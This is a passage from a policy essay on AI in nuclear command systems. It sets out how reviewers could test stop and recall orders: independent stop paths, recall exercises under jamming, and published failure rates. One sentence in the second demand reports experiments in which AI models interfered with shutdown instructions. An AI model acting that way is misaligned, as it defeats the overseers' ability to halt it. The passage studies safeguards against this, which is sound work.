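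RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study for the British government, finds that new technology in non-nuclear command systems can improve resilience and support decisions, but that greater connectivity gives attackers more ways in. RAND judges the present balance to be potentially destabilising and recommends that staff keep the skills to challenge machine-generated outputs and to work when systems degrade. For recall, that would mean practising how to send and check a stop order with the AI switched off.

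### What a reviewer could demand

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants independent "fail-safe" reviews to cover AI. It warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume, as they could in earlier reviews, that equipment behaves largely as designed and that engineers can test it adequately. A reviewer interested in stopping an attack could make four demands.

1. *A defined default on silence.* The designers should state what each part of the system does when it hears nothing. This includes the AI. If staff do not respond to a recommendation, the software might wait, ask somebody else or treat their silence as consent. Treating silence as consent before a launch would turn a communications failure into permission to attack.

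2. *A stop path independent of the launch path.* Stop orders should have their own transmitters, power, software and keys, so that the fault that caused a wrongful launch cannot also block the attempt to halt it. Experiments in which AI models have interfered with shutdown instructions are a further reason to keep the stop path outside the software that it has to stop. Independence has a price, since a separate path gives spies another set of secrets to steal. For today's silo missiles, the path could extend only as far as the launch equipment.

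3. *Exercises in which commanders send stop orders under jamming.* US Strategic Command began its annual nuclear exercise, Global Thunder, on 22 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s*, it tests the communications that transmit orders in a crisis. A reviewer could ask that some of those orders be recalls, sent without warning after crews have accepted an attack order. Some should be convincing forgeries, to check that crews reject the fakes and still obey the real ones. Separate exercise keys would keep an eavesdropper from recording a signal that worked in wartime.

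4. *Published failure rates.* A government should report missed stops and false stops separately, along with how long successful orders took. It should also separate results under jamming from the rest. If 89 of 90 stop orders arrive in clear conditions but only six of ten arrive under jamming, the overall success rate is 95 per cent, which conceals the figure that matters most in a war.

These tests would be feasible. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of stop orders get through, a reviewer would need about 60 successes in a row. To be equally confident that at least 99 per cent get through, the reviewer would need about 300. Many of the tests could take place on the ground, without launching anything. But the results would apply only to the software tested, so a major update to an AI model would require new tests.

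An article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch. Such a limit would give reviewers a standard, though nobody could confirm a very low probability by testing alone. A country could also meet the limit without having any means of stopping an attack. A separate limit on the probability of failing to stop an attack that should be stopped would close this gap.

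Military officials could reasonably object that detailed failure rates would show an enemy which kinds of jamming work. Governments could give the full figures to cleared auditors and publish only a range. A harder objection is that some governments might not want a reliable way to call off an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A government that published proof that it could call off its own attack might weaken such a threat.
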